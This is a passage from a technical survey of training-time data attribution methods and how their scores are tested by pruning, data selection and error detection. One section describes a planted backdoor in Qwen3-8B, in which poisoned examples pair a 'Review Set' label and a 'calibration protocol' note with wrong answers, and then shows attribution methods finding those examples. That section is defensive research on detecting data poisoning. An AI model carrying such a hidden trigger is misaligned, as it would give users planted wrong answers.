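| SGD-influence | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

SGD-influence computes the shift in the parameter exactly here. The remaining error of 0.03125 comes from the last multiplication, which uses the slope of the target loss and ignores its curvature. This error is much larger with C and D. Training ends at a target loss of zero, where the slope is also zero, so SGD-influence is zero for both examples even though removing either one raises the target loss by 0.5. In a large training set, one example usually shifts the parameters far less than this, so the slope gives a better estimate of the change in loss.

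Hara and colleagues work backwards through training to avoid tracking a separate shift for every example. During training, they save each step's batch, learning rate and parameters. They then start with a vector, the target's gradient at the final parameters, and go through the steps in reverse. At each step, they score every example in the batch by the dot product of its gradient with the current vector, then multiply the vector by $I - \eta_t K_t$. Software can do this multiplication without building the matrix $K_t$. One backward pass scores the whole training set, but only for one target, and it needs the saved parameters from every step.

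The theory offers only weak guarantees for the estimate. For losses with a single minimum and curvature within fixed limits, Hara and colleagues prove a bound on its error. But under the same assumptions, the true shift is always smaller than that bound, so an estimate of zero for every example would have a better guarantee. For neural networks, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* proves a bound that does not grow with the length of training, but it assumes that the curvature falls as training continues and that longer runs use smaller learning rates. Under that schedule, the learning rates add up to no more than a fixed amount, however many steps there are, so a longer run can't move the parameters much further than a short one. This explains much of the result.

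### Data value embedding

Hara and colleagues' backward pass has to start again for each new target. Yet the target's gradient appears only at one end of the formula, and the rest depends on the training run alone. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* computes that part once for each example and stores it:

$$E^{(s)}(z) = \eta_s \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \left(I - \eta_t K_t\right)\right] \nabla \ell(w_s, z).$$

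An example's data value embedding estimates how the final parameters would shift if the example were left out of training. The dot product of this embedding with a target's gradient at the final parameters is the SGD-influence score. The target can therefore be chosen after training, which In-Run Data Shapley does not allow.

The Hessians would make the embeddings too expensive for a large model. The method replaces each one with a sum over the batch, in which every example contributes the product of its gradient with itself. This is a common approximation for cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use. It turns the formula into a rule that works backwards from the end of training:

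$$E^{(s)}(z) = \eta_s \nabla \ell(w_s, z) - \eta_s \sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1} \sum_{y \in B_t} \big(\nabla \ell(w_t, y) \cdot \nabla \ell(w_s, z)\big)\, E^{(t)}(y).$$

The first term is the shift immediately after the update. The sum then subtracts part of the embedding of every later example $y$, and it subtracts more when the gradients of $y$ and $z$ are similar. If many documents about quantum computing follow an early one, the model would learn much the same things from them without it, just as B made up for A's absence, so the early document's effect on the final model shrinks. If very few others follow, the early document keeps most of its effect.

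The software summarizes the later examples in a matrix that it updates after each batch, so it does not have to revisit them all for each new embedding. It also compresses every gradient with a random projection, which reduces a long list of numbers to a short one while roughly preserving dot products. For a language model with 410 million parameters and 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, each embedding had 1,024 numbers and the whole set took up 171 gigabytes. The software computed and stored embeddings for 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient version of influence functions.

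For that model, the average score divided by the learning rate was very high for a short period at the start of training, stayed low for a long stretch, and then rose gradually towards the end. The earliest examples had large gradients, and later gradients were too small to undo much of their effect. Examples in the middle had more ordinary gradients, and many later updates diluted their effect. The final examples had few updates after them.

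The researchers also trained GPT-2 for three passes over a collection of Wikipedia articles and used one of the training passages, about a military video game, as the target. After the first pass, a passage about the history of a war scored highest, although one would expect the target's own copy to do so. The copy had appeared in the low-scoring stretch of training, and later text had diluted its estimated effect. After the second and third passes, the copy ranked first.

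### Following the change through AdamW

Data value embedding assumes SGD, under which removing an example affects later training only through the parameters. AdamW also keeps running averages of gradients and squared gradients, and removing the example changes those too.

In the first Adam step discussed earlier, two examples contribute 3 and 1 to a parameter's gradient. Removing the larger contribution does not change the parameter's value after the step, but it does change Adam's running averages. With averaging rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the average of gradients falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the average of squared gradients falls from 0.8 to 0.05.

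If the next batch has a gradient of 1 in both runs, Adam moves the parameter by 0.84 times the learning rate in the original run and by the full learning rate in the replay. Removing the example didn't change the update at its own step, but it made the next update 19% larger. SGD-influence would start with a shift of three times the learning rate, which never occurred.

The Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley also misses this delayed effect, because it holds the optimizer's history fixed and scores only the current update. AdamW-influence, the method of Deng and colleagues, follows the change through the history as well. It removes the example from the batch's gradient, not from the parameters, and then tracks three shifts: $\dot{w}$ in the parameters, $\dot{m}$ in the average of gradients, and $\dot{v}$ in the average of squares. With $g_t$ for the batch's gradient and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$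 for the averaging rates, the shifts in the averages at each later step are

$$\dot{m}_t = \beta_1 \dot{m}_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, K_t \dot{w}_t, \qquad \dot{v}_t = \beta_2 \dot{v}_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t \odot K_t \dot{w}_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. In each formula, the first term is what remains of the earlier shift. The second is new, and arises because the shifted parameters produce a different gradient. The method then works out how the shifted averages change AdamW's next update, which gives the new shift in the parameters, and repeats this until the end of training.

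Like data value embedding, AdamW-influence does the calculation backwards, so one pass covers all the training examples. Its running matrix is three times as wide because it tracks three shifts, and it needs about three times the memory and computation. Deng and colleagues checked the derivation by setting the averaging rates to zero and removing the divisor, which turns the method back into SGD-influence.

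They compressed the gradients by keeping a random selection of the parameters and ignoring the rest. They could not use random projection because it mixes the parameters together, and AdamW divides each parameter's update by a separate number. For language models, they averaged the scores from ten random selections.

AdamW-influence is still a first-order estimate, so it is less accurate when one example dominates a batch. In the example with contributions of 3 and 1, the formula estimates that removing the larger one lowers the average of squares by 1.2. That is impossible, because the average was only 0.8 and cannot be negative. The true fall is 0.75. Each example in a large batch normally contributes a much smaller share, which makes the estimate more accurate. In all four of Deng and colleagues' settings, AdamW-influence predicted the order of the effects measured in replayed runs better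 than SGD-influence did.

### Behaviour, intervention and training process

SGD-influence estimates A's effect as 0.0625, while the measured effect is 0.09375, and a better approximation could close that gap. A's step credit of 0.375 also differs from the measured effect, but a better calculation would not fix this because step credit measures a different quantity. Li and colleagues call the first kind of disagreement approximation error and the second specification mismatch.

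In their framework, an influence depends on the behaviour, the change to the data (which they call the intervention) and the training process. Let $B$ be the behaviour, measured on a query, which is the example whose result we want to explain. Writing $\theta$ for the original model's parameters and $\theta_k$ for those of the model that results from intervening on example $k$, the influence of $k$ on query $q$ is

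$$I(q, k) = \mathbb{E}\left[B(q; \theta_k) - B(q; \theta)\right].$$

$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over any randomness in training. A's step credit and its trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect have the same behaviour (the target loss) and the same intervention (dropping A from one update). They differ in the process, which ends right after that update for step credit and at the end of the run for the leave-one-out effect.

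Li and colleagues tested how much each choice matters using logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum in this setup. In each run, they trained it on 20,000 FashionMNIST images to recognize items of clothing. For each of 1,000 query images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence, changed one of the three choices, and ranked them again.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.408 means that about 70% of image pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

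| Choice that changed | Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 87% |
| Behaviour | Loss and raw class score | 0.408 | 70% |
| Intervention | Removal and the smallest extra weight | 0.980 | 99% |
| Intervention | Removal and the largest extra weight | 0.771 | 89% |
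| Process | One update and five updates | 0.957 | 98% |
| Process | One update and full re-optimization | 0.043 | 52% |

The raw class score, or logit, is the number the classifier gives the query's class before converting the scores to probabilities. Unlike the loss, it ignores the competing classes. The hard margin subtracts the highest competing score from the logit. The soft margin gives the same ranking as the loss because it is a fixed function of the loss and improves whenever the loss does.

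Giving an image a tiny amount of extra weight produced almost the same ranking as removing it, once the signs were aligned. But the two methods gave an image's influence the same sign only 78% of the time. Someone who discards all the examples with negative scores may therefore discard too many or too few, even if the ranking is nearly perfect.

The largest difference came from the training process. Taking one gradient step on an image and fully re-optimizing the model with slightly more weight on that image gave almost unrelated rankings. Only 38% of the images in the top 5% of one ranking were also in the top 5% of the other. Influence functions estimate the result of re-optimizing, so on this model they would look nearly worthless as predictions of a single step, as would single-step scores as predictions of re-optimizing.

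Li and colleagues took their single steps from a finished model, whereas training-time methods score the updates of the actual run. The figure of 0.043 therefore doesn't measure how far In-Run Data Shapley is from any kind of retraining. A small neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, gave similar results for behaviour and process, including a tau of 0.058 between one step and re-optimization. The network's rankings from removal and from extra weight were also almost unrelated. But a network's loss does not have a single minimum, so it is harder to rule out that some of this disagreement came from the computation.

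A test of attribution scores therefore has to specify all three choices and match them to what the method estimates, because a score could be exactly right for one experiment and badly wrong for another. If the spam filter's engineers report only that they removed email 417 and measured the result, they might have dropped it from one update, from every pass through the data, or from the data set before training a new filter in a new order. They might have measured the filter's loss or the amount of spam it caught.

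## Testing scores by removing or choosing training data

Suppose the engineers with the spam filter now have a training-time score for each of their 10,000 emails. They can train a new filter without the worst-scoring emails, or they can use scores during training to choose the emails for each update. Researchers have used both kinds of experiment to support training-time attribution. How much we can learn from a good result depends largely on which other models the researchers trained for comparison.

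### Removing examples and training again

The removal experiment is a form of offline selection, which means scoring data over a complete run and then training a new model on the chosen part. A full version has five steps:

1. Train a model on all the data and score every example against a set of target examples.
2. Remove the examples with the lowest scores, either a fixed share of them or everything below zero.
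3. Train a new model from scratch on the rest, with the same settings.
4. Train a comparison model after removing the same number of examples at random.
5. Measure both models on test examples that did not serve as the target, and repeat the training with several random seeds.

Removing 1,000 emails by score changes both which emails the filter learns from and how many. With a fixed number of passes through the data, it also reduces the number of training updates. The engineers can control for both effects by training another filter after removing 1,000 emails at random. Any consistent difference between the two filters then comes from which emails were removed. Some researchers also train a model without the highest-scoring examples. If the scores are informative, this model should do worse than one trained after removing the same number at random.

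Comparing against random removal does not show whether attribution was necessary. If 400 of the 1,000 discarded emails are blank, a rule that deletes blank emails might produce much of the same gain. Testing this requires training another comparison model on data cleaned by the simpler rule.

The experiment also applies scores from one run to a new run, with different data in a different order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that judging data quality needs a measure of influence that doesn't depend on the random seed, while run-specific scores are suited to explaining a particular model. Scores could therefore be accurate for the original run and still do badly in this test.

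### Cleaning the Pile

In their main test of this kind, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on a random subset of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens, and scored the training text against the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the training text had negative second-order scores. They removed that text and trained a new GPT-2 for 10,000 steps, which reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original run. Removing text by first-order scores reduced the number of steps by about as much, so the curvature term, which takes more compute, brought no clear benefit here.

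The 16% is a share of the passages used in training, which contain far fewer than 10 billion tokens. Each step used 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, so 20,000 steps covered 320,000 passages, or about 328 million tokens, roughly 3% of the subset. Removing 16% of those passages leaves about 269,000. A run of 10,000 steps needs only 160,000, so the new model could train without seeing any passage twice.

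The published version compares the new model with the original run and with a model trained on text filtered by influence functions, which improved a little more slowly. It reports no random-removal control and no repeated seeds for the Pile. The lack of a random control matters less than it would for a small data set. When a model sees each passage only once and the number of steps is fixed, removing random passages just gives it a different random sample of the same text. The original run was already trained on such a sample.

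Without repeated runs, however, we can't tell how much the number of steps varies by chance. The test loss falls slowly once the model has learned the basics, so a small difference in loss can make it look as if the model needed far fewer steps. If the loss is falling by 0.01 every 500 steps, for example, a model with a loss 0.05 lower appears to be 2,500 steps ahead. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger language model, Pythia-410M, and its test loss also fell much faster when it was trained on the cleaned text. This makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance.

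The low-scoring text included passages of meaningless numbers and symbols, and many blank passages from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers. In-Run Data Shapley clearly found some bad data, but Wang and colleagues did not compare it with a simple rule for removing blank or garbled text, so we don't know how much of the improvement required attribution. They also found negative scores for several passages that looked normal, and suggest that these differed from the validation text.

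Finding the bad text took more steps than removing it saved, at least for a single model. The new run lasted 10,000 steps, so a 25% saving is at most about 3,300 steps, while the scoring run took 20,000. Cleaning is worthwhile only if people reuse the cleaned data or need the scores for another purpose.

### A smaller test with random selection

Wang and colleagues did include random selection in an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had wrong labels. They kept the highest-scoring 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the images and trained ResNet18, an image classifier that had already learned from a much larger collection. They repeated this three times with different sets of images. The table gives the average test accuracy for some of the methods, in percent:

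| How they chose the images | Keep 20% | Keep 40% | Keep 60% | Keep 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 35.0 | 46.1 | 52.5 | 55.9 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | 34.4 | 47.2 | 54.1 | 58.0 |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | 34.2 | 47.3 | 54.4 | 58.0 |
| Influence functions | 32.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| Shapley values from retraining | 31.7 | 46.8 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| KNN-Shapley | 35.4 | 47.8 | 52.5 | 56.3 |

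KNN-Shapley scores an image by how it affects a simple classifier that copies the labels of the nearest images. It did best when Wang and colleagues kept 20% or 40% of the images, but at 80% it did worse than every other scoring method in the table. Which method looks best can therefore depend on the share of images a researcher keeps.

In-Run Data Shapley beat random selection most clearly at 80%, by 2.1 percentage points, with standard deviations across runs of only 0.3 to 0.4 points. At 20% it did slightly worse than random selection, though by less than the variation between runs, and most of the other methods also did worse than random selection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety, because images with high scores can resemble one another.

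Choosing 80% of the images meant discarding 200, so the task was mostly to find the 100 with wrong labels. At this share, influence functions did as well as In-Run Data Shapley, although they estimate a different quantity. The Shapley values from retraining did slightly worse despite requiring 1,000 training runs. Wang and colleagues treat the experiment as a sanity check because they did not design their method for selecting data.

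### Pruning SST-2 with Adam and SGD

*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* includes a more complete set of comparisons. Ding and colleagues used 5,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, for five passes with AdamW and scored the sentences with their Adam formula. They then removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the sentences, choosing the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring or a random set, retrained with AdamW, and measured accuracy on 872 validation sentences. They repeated everything using SGD for both scoring and training. They say all the results are averages over three seeds.

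The last column converts the advantage of removing the lowest-scoring sentences over removing random ones into a number of validation sentences:

| Scores and training | Share removed | Accuracy, lowest removed | Accuracy, random removed | Accuracy, highest removed | Advantage over random, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 10% | 88.76% | 87.04% | 85.55% | 15 |
| AdamW | 20% | 87.16% | 86.81% | 86.12% | 3 |
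| AdamW | 30% | 86.81% | 86.01% | 84.98% | 7 |
| SGD | 10% | 83.92% | 81.31% | 81.19% | 23 |
| SGD | 20% | 82.28% | 77.06% | 76.49% | 46 |
| SGD | 30% | 71.17% | 67.60% | 63.83% | 31 |

In every row, removing the lowest-scoring sentences gave the best accuracy and removing the highest-scoring ones gave the worst. Three models could finish in that order by chance one time in six, so six rows in the same order are good evidence that the scores contain useful information. (They are not six fully independent tests, because the lowest 20% includes the lowest 10%.)

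The size of the advantage under AdamW is much less certain. If two models are equally good and there are 60 sentences that only one of them gets right, chance would typically produce a gap of about 8 sentences between their scores. Averaging three independent pairs of models would reduce that to 4 or 5. By this rough estimate, an advantage of 15 sentences is unlikely to be noise, 7 is doubtful, and 3 means very little. Ding and colleagues don't report the spread between seeds, which would have allowed a better estimate.

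The AdamW figures look like results from single runs rather than averages of three. All nine correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 872. An average of three runs would usually include a third or two thirds of an answer, and nine such averages would all be whole numbers only about once in 20,000 times. If the figures are from single runs, even a gap of 15 sentences is only about twice the typical gap due to chance. Five of the SGD figures match neither whole numbers nor thirds, so Ding and colleagues may have calculated the two halves of the table differently.

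Ding and colleagues also report no result for a model trained on all 5,000 sentences. They write that pruning sometimes improved validation performance, but their table shows only that removing low-scoring sentences was better than removing the same number at random. Under AdamW, accuracy fell as they removed more of the lowest-scoring sentences. Without the full-data result, we can't tell whether removing the first 10% improved accuracy or only reduced it less than random removal did. They also don't say, in describing the experiment, which examples they used as the target. If those examples came from the same 872 validation sentences used to measure accuracy, removal by score had an advantage over random removal.

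Ding and colleagues also conclude from the lower accuracies under SGD that contribution estimates and pruning decisions do not transfer from one optimizer to another. But they changed the scoring formula and the training optimizer together, along with the learning rate and its schedule, and they never used one optimizer's scores to prune data for the other. The lower accuracies could simply mean that SGD trained this model less well. The results for random removal also suggest this. Removing 30% of the data instead of 10% lowered accuracy by almost 14 percentage points under SGD, compared with about 1 point under AdamW. Because the number of passes was fixed, removing more data also reduced the number of updates from about 1,400 to 1,100, which would affect accuracy more if the model was still learning quickly.

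The SGD scores beat random removal by 23, 46 and 31 sentences, while the Adam scores beat it by 15, 3 and 7. A badly trained model may gain more from losing its worst examples, so this larger advantage doesn't show that the SGD scores are more accurate. To find out whether the Adam formula chooses better data, researchers would have to score the same AdamW run with both formulas, prune the data separately with each, and retrain with AdamW both times.

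### Choosing the data for each update

Online selection tests scores within a single run:

1. Draw a batch of candidates that is larger than the update needs.
2. Score the candidates with the current model and keep some of them, often half.
3. Update the model on those and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until training ends.
5. Compare the finished model with one that chose the same number of candidates at random at every step.

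In this experiment, the scores apply to the model currently being trained, so they do not have to carry over to a new run. They only have to be good enough to pick useful examples for the next update. But the experiment tests the selection procedure as well as the scores. Two methods that use the same scores may produce different models if one takes the highest-scoring half of each batch and the other samples at random, favoring high scores.

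A fair comparison is also harder to define than in offline selection. Suppose one run trains on a selected half of each batch and another trains on the whole batch, for the same number of steps. The selective run updates the model on half as many examples, but it still processes nearly every example in the batch to compute the scores. If the comparison run instead trains on a random half, both runs use the same number of examples per update, but the selective run needs more computation. *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* avoids part of this problem by keeping every example and changing how strongly each one affects the update. Its method, ADAPT, did better than offline selection and earlier online methods with the same total computation. However, ADAPT weights examples by similarity-based quality signals, so its success is not direct evidence for attribution scores.

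### GREATS and the random half

In the GREATS experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on half of each batch and compared the results with regular training on the whole batch. They also compared GREATS with other ways of choosing half the batch. MaxLoss takes the examples with the highest loss, and GradNorm takes those with the largest gradients. The main results are the accuracy, in percent, of two fine-tuned language models on MMLU, which tests knowledge of school and university subjects, and TyDiQA, which tests question answering in several languages.

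| Method | Llama-2-7B on MMLU | Mistral-7B on TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 50.4 | 54.3 |
| GradNorm | 50.4 | 53.4 |
| MaxLoss | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| GREATS | 54.2 | 55.0 |

The 3.8-point gain on MMLU is larger, but it may have been measured on few questions. Wang and colleagues tested nine randomly chosen subjects, and every subject accuracy they report is an even percentage, which is what 50 questions per subject would produce. If there were 50 per subject, the model trained with GREATS answered 17 more of the 450 questions correctly than the regularly trained model did. Wang and colleagues also ran each selection experiment only once. By the same reasoning as for SST-2, if the two models differed on 80 questions, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 9 questions.

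The loss curves are stronger evidence because they measure how much probability the model gives to each word, instead of counting right and wrong answers. In all the fine-tuning experiments, test loss fell faster with GREATS than with the other methods. One of these, SBERT, selects text that resembles the target examples, so GREATS did more than match texts by their general meaning. But Wang and colleagues call the improvement marginal in pretraining GPT-2 Small, where the target came from the same collection as the training data, and say that GREATS often improves performance on practical tasks only slightly.

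GREATS still did better than regular training on MMLU when it had only two target examples. Wang and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice questions have an unusual format, and that a few examples are enough to find training data that teaches it. If so, some of the gain came from the model learning the questions' format rather than the knowledge they test.

None of these comparisons used a random half of each batch. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) supplies that comparison for a later model, Llama-3.1-8B. Its researchers averaged accuracy over four tests covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. They also repeated the experiment after corrupting 20% or 40% of the answers in the training data:

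| Method | Corrupted share of chosen data (when 20% is corrupted) | No corruption | 20% corrupted | 40% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular training | 20.0% | 54.20 | 51.10 | 47.35 |
| Random selection | 20.0% | 52.55 | 49.60 | 45.70 |
| MaxLoss | 43.6% | 52.78 | 47.20 | 41.90 |
| CRAIG | 29.8% | 53.40 | 49.80 | 45.60 |
| GradMatch | 27.5% | 53.68 | 50.20 | 46.30 |
| GREATS | 9.8% | 54.58 | 52.70 | 50.10 |
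| UDS | 15.2% | 56.03 | 53.05 | 49.40 |
| Loom | 3.6% | 56.53 | 55.40 | 53.30 |

Random selection did about 1.6 points worse than regular training, so training on less of each batch hurt performance. With clean data, GREATS did 2.0 points better than random selection but only 0.4 points better than regular training. Its advantage over random selection grew to 4.4 points when 40% of the answers were corrupt, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from avoiding bad data.

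Some methods would have wrongly looked useful or useless without a comparison to random selection. CRAIG and GradMatch choose examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a larger set. With clean data, both did worse than regular training but better than random selection. With 40% corruption, random selection did as well as CRAIG. MaxLoss did much worse than random selection when the data included corrupt answers, because it selects examples with a high loss, and corrupt answers tend to have one.

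Loom, the method the paper introduces, did best at every level of corruption. It produced better models than GREATS, even though GREATS's scores estimate contributions to a target behaviour and Loom's only compare gradients within the batch.

GREATS reached regular training's final accuracy in 88% as many steps, but each step took longer, so it needed 96% as much time.

### Choosing pretraining data with MATES and OPUS

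Yu and colleagues compared MATES with random selection by pretraining models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They tested each model on nine tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | How it chooses text | 410 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
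|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No preference | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| DSIR | Resemblance to Wikipedia | 44.3 | 46.3 |
| DsDm | Influence estimates from a separate model | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| QuRating | Quality ratings learned from a larger language model | 45.2 | 46.9 |
| SemDeDup | Removes passages with nearly the same meaning | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| MATES | Regularly updated one-step scores | 45.8 | 47.5 |

MATES gained 1.3 points over random selection for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one. Removing near-duplicates, a simpler method that involves no attribution, gained 0.7 points for both models, more than half of MATES's improvement.

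If the nine tasks are independent, the gains are roughly two standard errors. The standard error of each average is then about 0.45 points, and that of the difference between two models is about 0.6. Yu and colleagues list a larger standard error for each average, about 1.4 points, which would make the gains look no larger than the noise. That figure matches the average of the nine tasks' standard errors, which is too large because errors on separate tasks partly cancel when one averages the accuracies. The larger model also did better than its random counterpart on all nine tasks. However, these standard errors reflect only the limited number of test questions, and results might vary more between training runs with different random choices.

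The model trained on randomly selected data used as many tokens as the MATES model but less computation, because its data did not need scoring. Yu and colleagues accounted for this by plotting accuracy against total computation. At 1 billion parameters, MATES matched the random model's performance with 43.3% of the computation, including the computation used to select data.

They also tested a version that learned to predict the scores from one checkpoint and never updated them. Accuracy dropped notably, especially early in training. This experiment tells us more about the scores than a comparison with random selection, because both versions chose text in the same way and differed mainly in whether the scores suited the current model. The earlier comparison with fresh probes showed that the outdated predictions were also less accurate estimates of the one-step effects.

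A model's average score can stay nearly the same while its scores on individual tasks change. In a short final stage of training, Yu and colleagues used the measured one-step scores directly and tried different targets. When they replaced LAMBADA with FLAN, a collection of instructions, accuracy on easy school science questions rose from 42.2% to 45.1%, while accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 59.1% to 56.2%. The average over all the tasks barely changed, from 45.9% to 46.0%.

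*OPUS* (2026) compares online selection with random selection at a larger scale. In the main experiments, every method updated the model on 30 billion tokens. GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) averaged 2.2 percentage points higher accuracy over ten benchmarks when trained on data chosen by OPUS than when trained on randomly selected data. Scoring added 4.7% to the computation. When the researchers continued pretraining Qwen3-8B-Base (8 billion parameters) on scientific text, half a billion tokens chosen by OPUS gave better results than 3 billion tokens without selection.

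OPUS builds its target set from pretraining documents that resemble the benchmarks' validation questions. Some of its gain over random selection could therefore come from using information about what the tests cover, which random selection lacks. One direct check would be to train another model on the same number of tokens, using documents chosen only for their resemblance to those questions.

OPUS's scores were rough. To save computation, it scored each training sequence from only 512 tokens, although the sequences were 6,144 tokens long for GPT-2 XL and 24,576 for the smaller GPT-2 Large. For GPT-2 Large, that is about 2% of the text that then updated the model. Because a small target batch gives a noisy estimate of which text will help, OPUS also chooses sequences partly at random, favoring those with higher scores.

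## Testing scores by asking for a known source or a known error

Suppose the engineers deliberately mislabel 200 of their 10,000 emails, train the spam filter and score every email. If the scores identify harmful examples, those 200 should rank near the top. To test whether scores can find the source of an output, researchers similarly train a model on documents that state an invented fact, ask it about the fact, and see how high those documents rank. Such tests need only one training run because they check the ranking directly instead of evaluating a second model. However, they compare the ranking with the examples the experimenter expects to matter, without measuring whether those examples did matter.

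Several measures can summarize the results. Recall is the share of the known examples that rank above some cut-off. Precision is the share of the places above the cut-off that known examples fill. The area under the precision-recall curve combines all the cut-offs, and averaging the precision at each known example's place in the ranking approximates it. If a list of ten emails has its two mislabelled ones in places 1 and 4, the precisions are 1 and 0.5, and the average is 0.75. A random ranking scores about the share of known examples in the data, which is 0.02 for the engineers' 200 emails.

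### Mislabelled images

Wrong labels are common in training data scraped from the web and labelled by rough rules or non-experts, as Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*. Li and colleagues, who define an influence by its behaviour, intervention and training process, tested how well attribution finds such errors. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 9,000 of them mislabelled, and used another 5,000 images with verified labels as the target. They ranked the training images by estimated harm to the target and measured the target behaviour in three ways: the loss, the logit of the correct class, and the hard margin.

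The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three training runs. Random ranking scored 0.198.

| Method | Loss | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim (gradients of the finished model) | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn (gradients at several checkpoints) | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA (an influence function) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA looks much better than TracIn with the loss, but TracIn looks better with the logit. A comparison that used only the loss, the usual default, would have badly underrated TracIn. But an engineer with real data has no list of wrong labels to use to find out that the logit works better.

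In TracIn's ranking with the loss, 81% of the top 1% of images had wrong labels. Yet a randomly chosen mislabelled image outranked a randomly chosen correctly labelled one only 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. Many of the remaining mislabelled images must therefore have ranked below correctly labelled ones. Checking only the top of the ranking would not have revealed this.

Li and colleagues also removed the top 10% of each ranking, or 4,500 images, and retrained the classifier. When TracIn used the logit, its list contained about 3,740 mislabelled images, and removing the whole list raised test accuracy by 3.2 percentage points. When it used the loss, the list contained about 2,420, and accuracy rose by 1.1 points. In this test, the version that found more errors also produced a better model. Removing images at random lowered accuracy.

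The experiment doesn't compare TracIn with a simple rule, such as removing the images with the highest training loss. Such a rule might also find many wrong labels, as MaxLoss did with corrupt answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of TracIn's success at finding errors required attribution.

Scores from data sets with different amounts of noise are also hard to compare. With the logit, TracIn scored 0.329 when 5% of the labels were wrong and 0.800 when 40% were. But random ranking would score about 0.05 and 0.40, so TracIn did better relative to chance when errors were rare.

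### Corrupted answers and a backdoor

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on the language model Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 school science questions with answers and explanations. In 500 examples they replaced the answer with a wrong one, and in another 500 they replaced the explanation with one from a different question. They tried to find each group separately, so a random ranking would score 0.10.

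Four attribution methods scored between 0.64 and 0.94 at finding the wrong answers when behaviour was measured by the logit or margin of the answer, but only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was measured by the loss on the explanation. GradSim was better at finding the swapped explanations with the explanation loss (0.596) than with the answer margin (0.242). The methods found whichever kind of error affected the behaviour being measured.

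In another experiment, they planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a particular signal appears. Each of 500 poisoned examples had a question labelled as part of a "Review Set", a note that a "calibration protocol" was active, and a wrong answer. Another 500 examples had the same note but belonged to a "Practice Set" and had correct answers, so a method could not succeed just by looking for the note. The fine-tuned model gave the planted wrong answer to 80.9% of new questions that had both the "Review Set" label and the note.

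TracIn scored 0.872 at finding the poisoned examples when it used the answer's logit and 0.481 when it used the loss on the whole response. GradSim, which compares the same kind of gradients but only in the finished model, scored 0.221 with the logit. This is good evidence that earlier checkpoints can help. A likely reason is that the finished model already gives the planted answers, so its gradients on the poisoned examples are small, while at earlier checkpoints the model was still learning the rule.

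The advantage was smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned the backdoor less well and gave the planted answer only 49% of the time. There, TracIn scored 0.464, and comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which uses no gradients, scored 0.626.

For Qwen3-8B, Li and colleagues removed the top 10% of TracIn's logit ranking and fine-tuned the model again. The backdoor's success rate fell from 80.9% to 5.3%. Removing exactly the 500 poisoned examples lowered it to 5.0%. TracIn's top 10% contained about 420 of the 500, so the remaining 80 or so were too few to teach the model the backdoor.

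### The original of a paraphrased text

Wang and colleagues tested whether In-Run Data Shapley can find a training text when given a reworded version of it. They took three texts from GPT-2's training data: a Wikipedia passage about a Malaysian band, a CNN passage about Barack Obama's election, and a passage from a Princeton website about making ammonia. GPT-4 helped write four queries for each text. One repeated the original after a writing instruction, two were paraphrases, the second further from the original than the first, and one was a new text on a loosely similar topic. For the band passage, the new text was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz.

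They used each query as the target and recorded the original's rank among about 320,000 training texts. They did the same with BM25, a formula that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* repeats the test on a smaller model, DistilGPT-2, with about 1,000 candidate texts. The table gives the average rank of the original, where 1 is best. The SGD columns use the first-order formula.

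| Query | GPT-2: SGD scores | GPT-2: BM25 | DistilGPT-2: SGD scores | DistilGPT-2: Adam scores | DistilGPT-2: BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly identical | 1 | 1 | 166.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 150.0 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Distant paraphrase | 32.3 | 1.6 | 192.6 | 96.6 | 169.8 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 20,917.3 | 233.0 | 69.4 | 328.4 |

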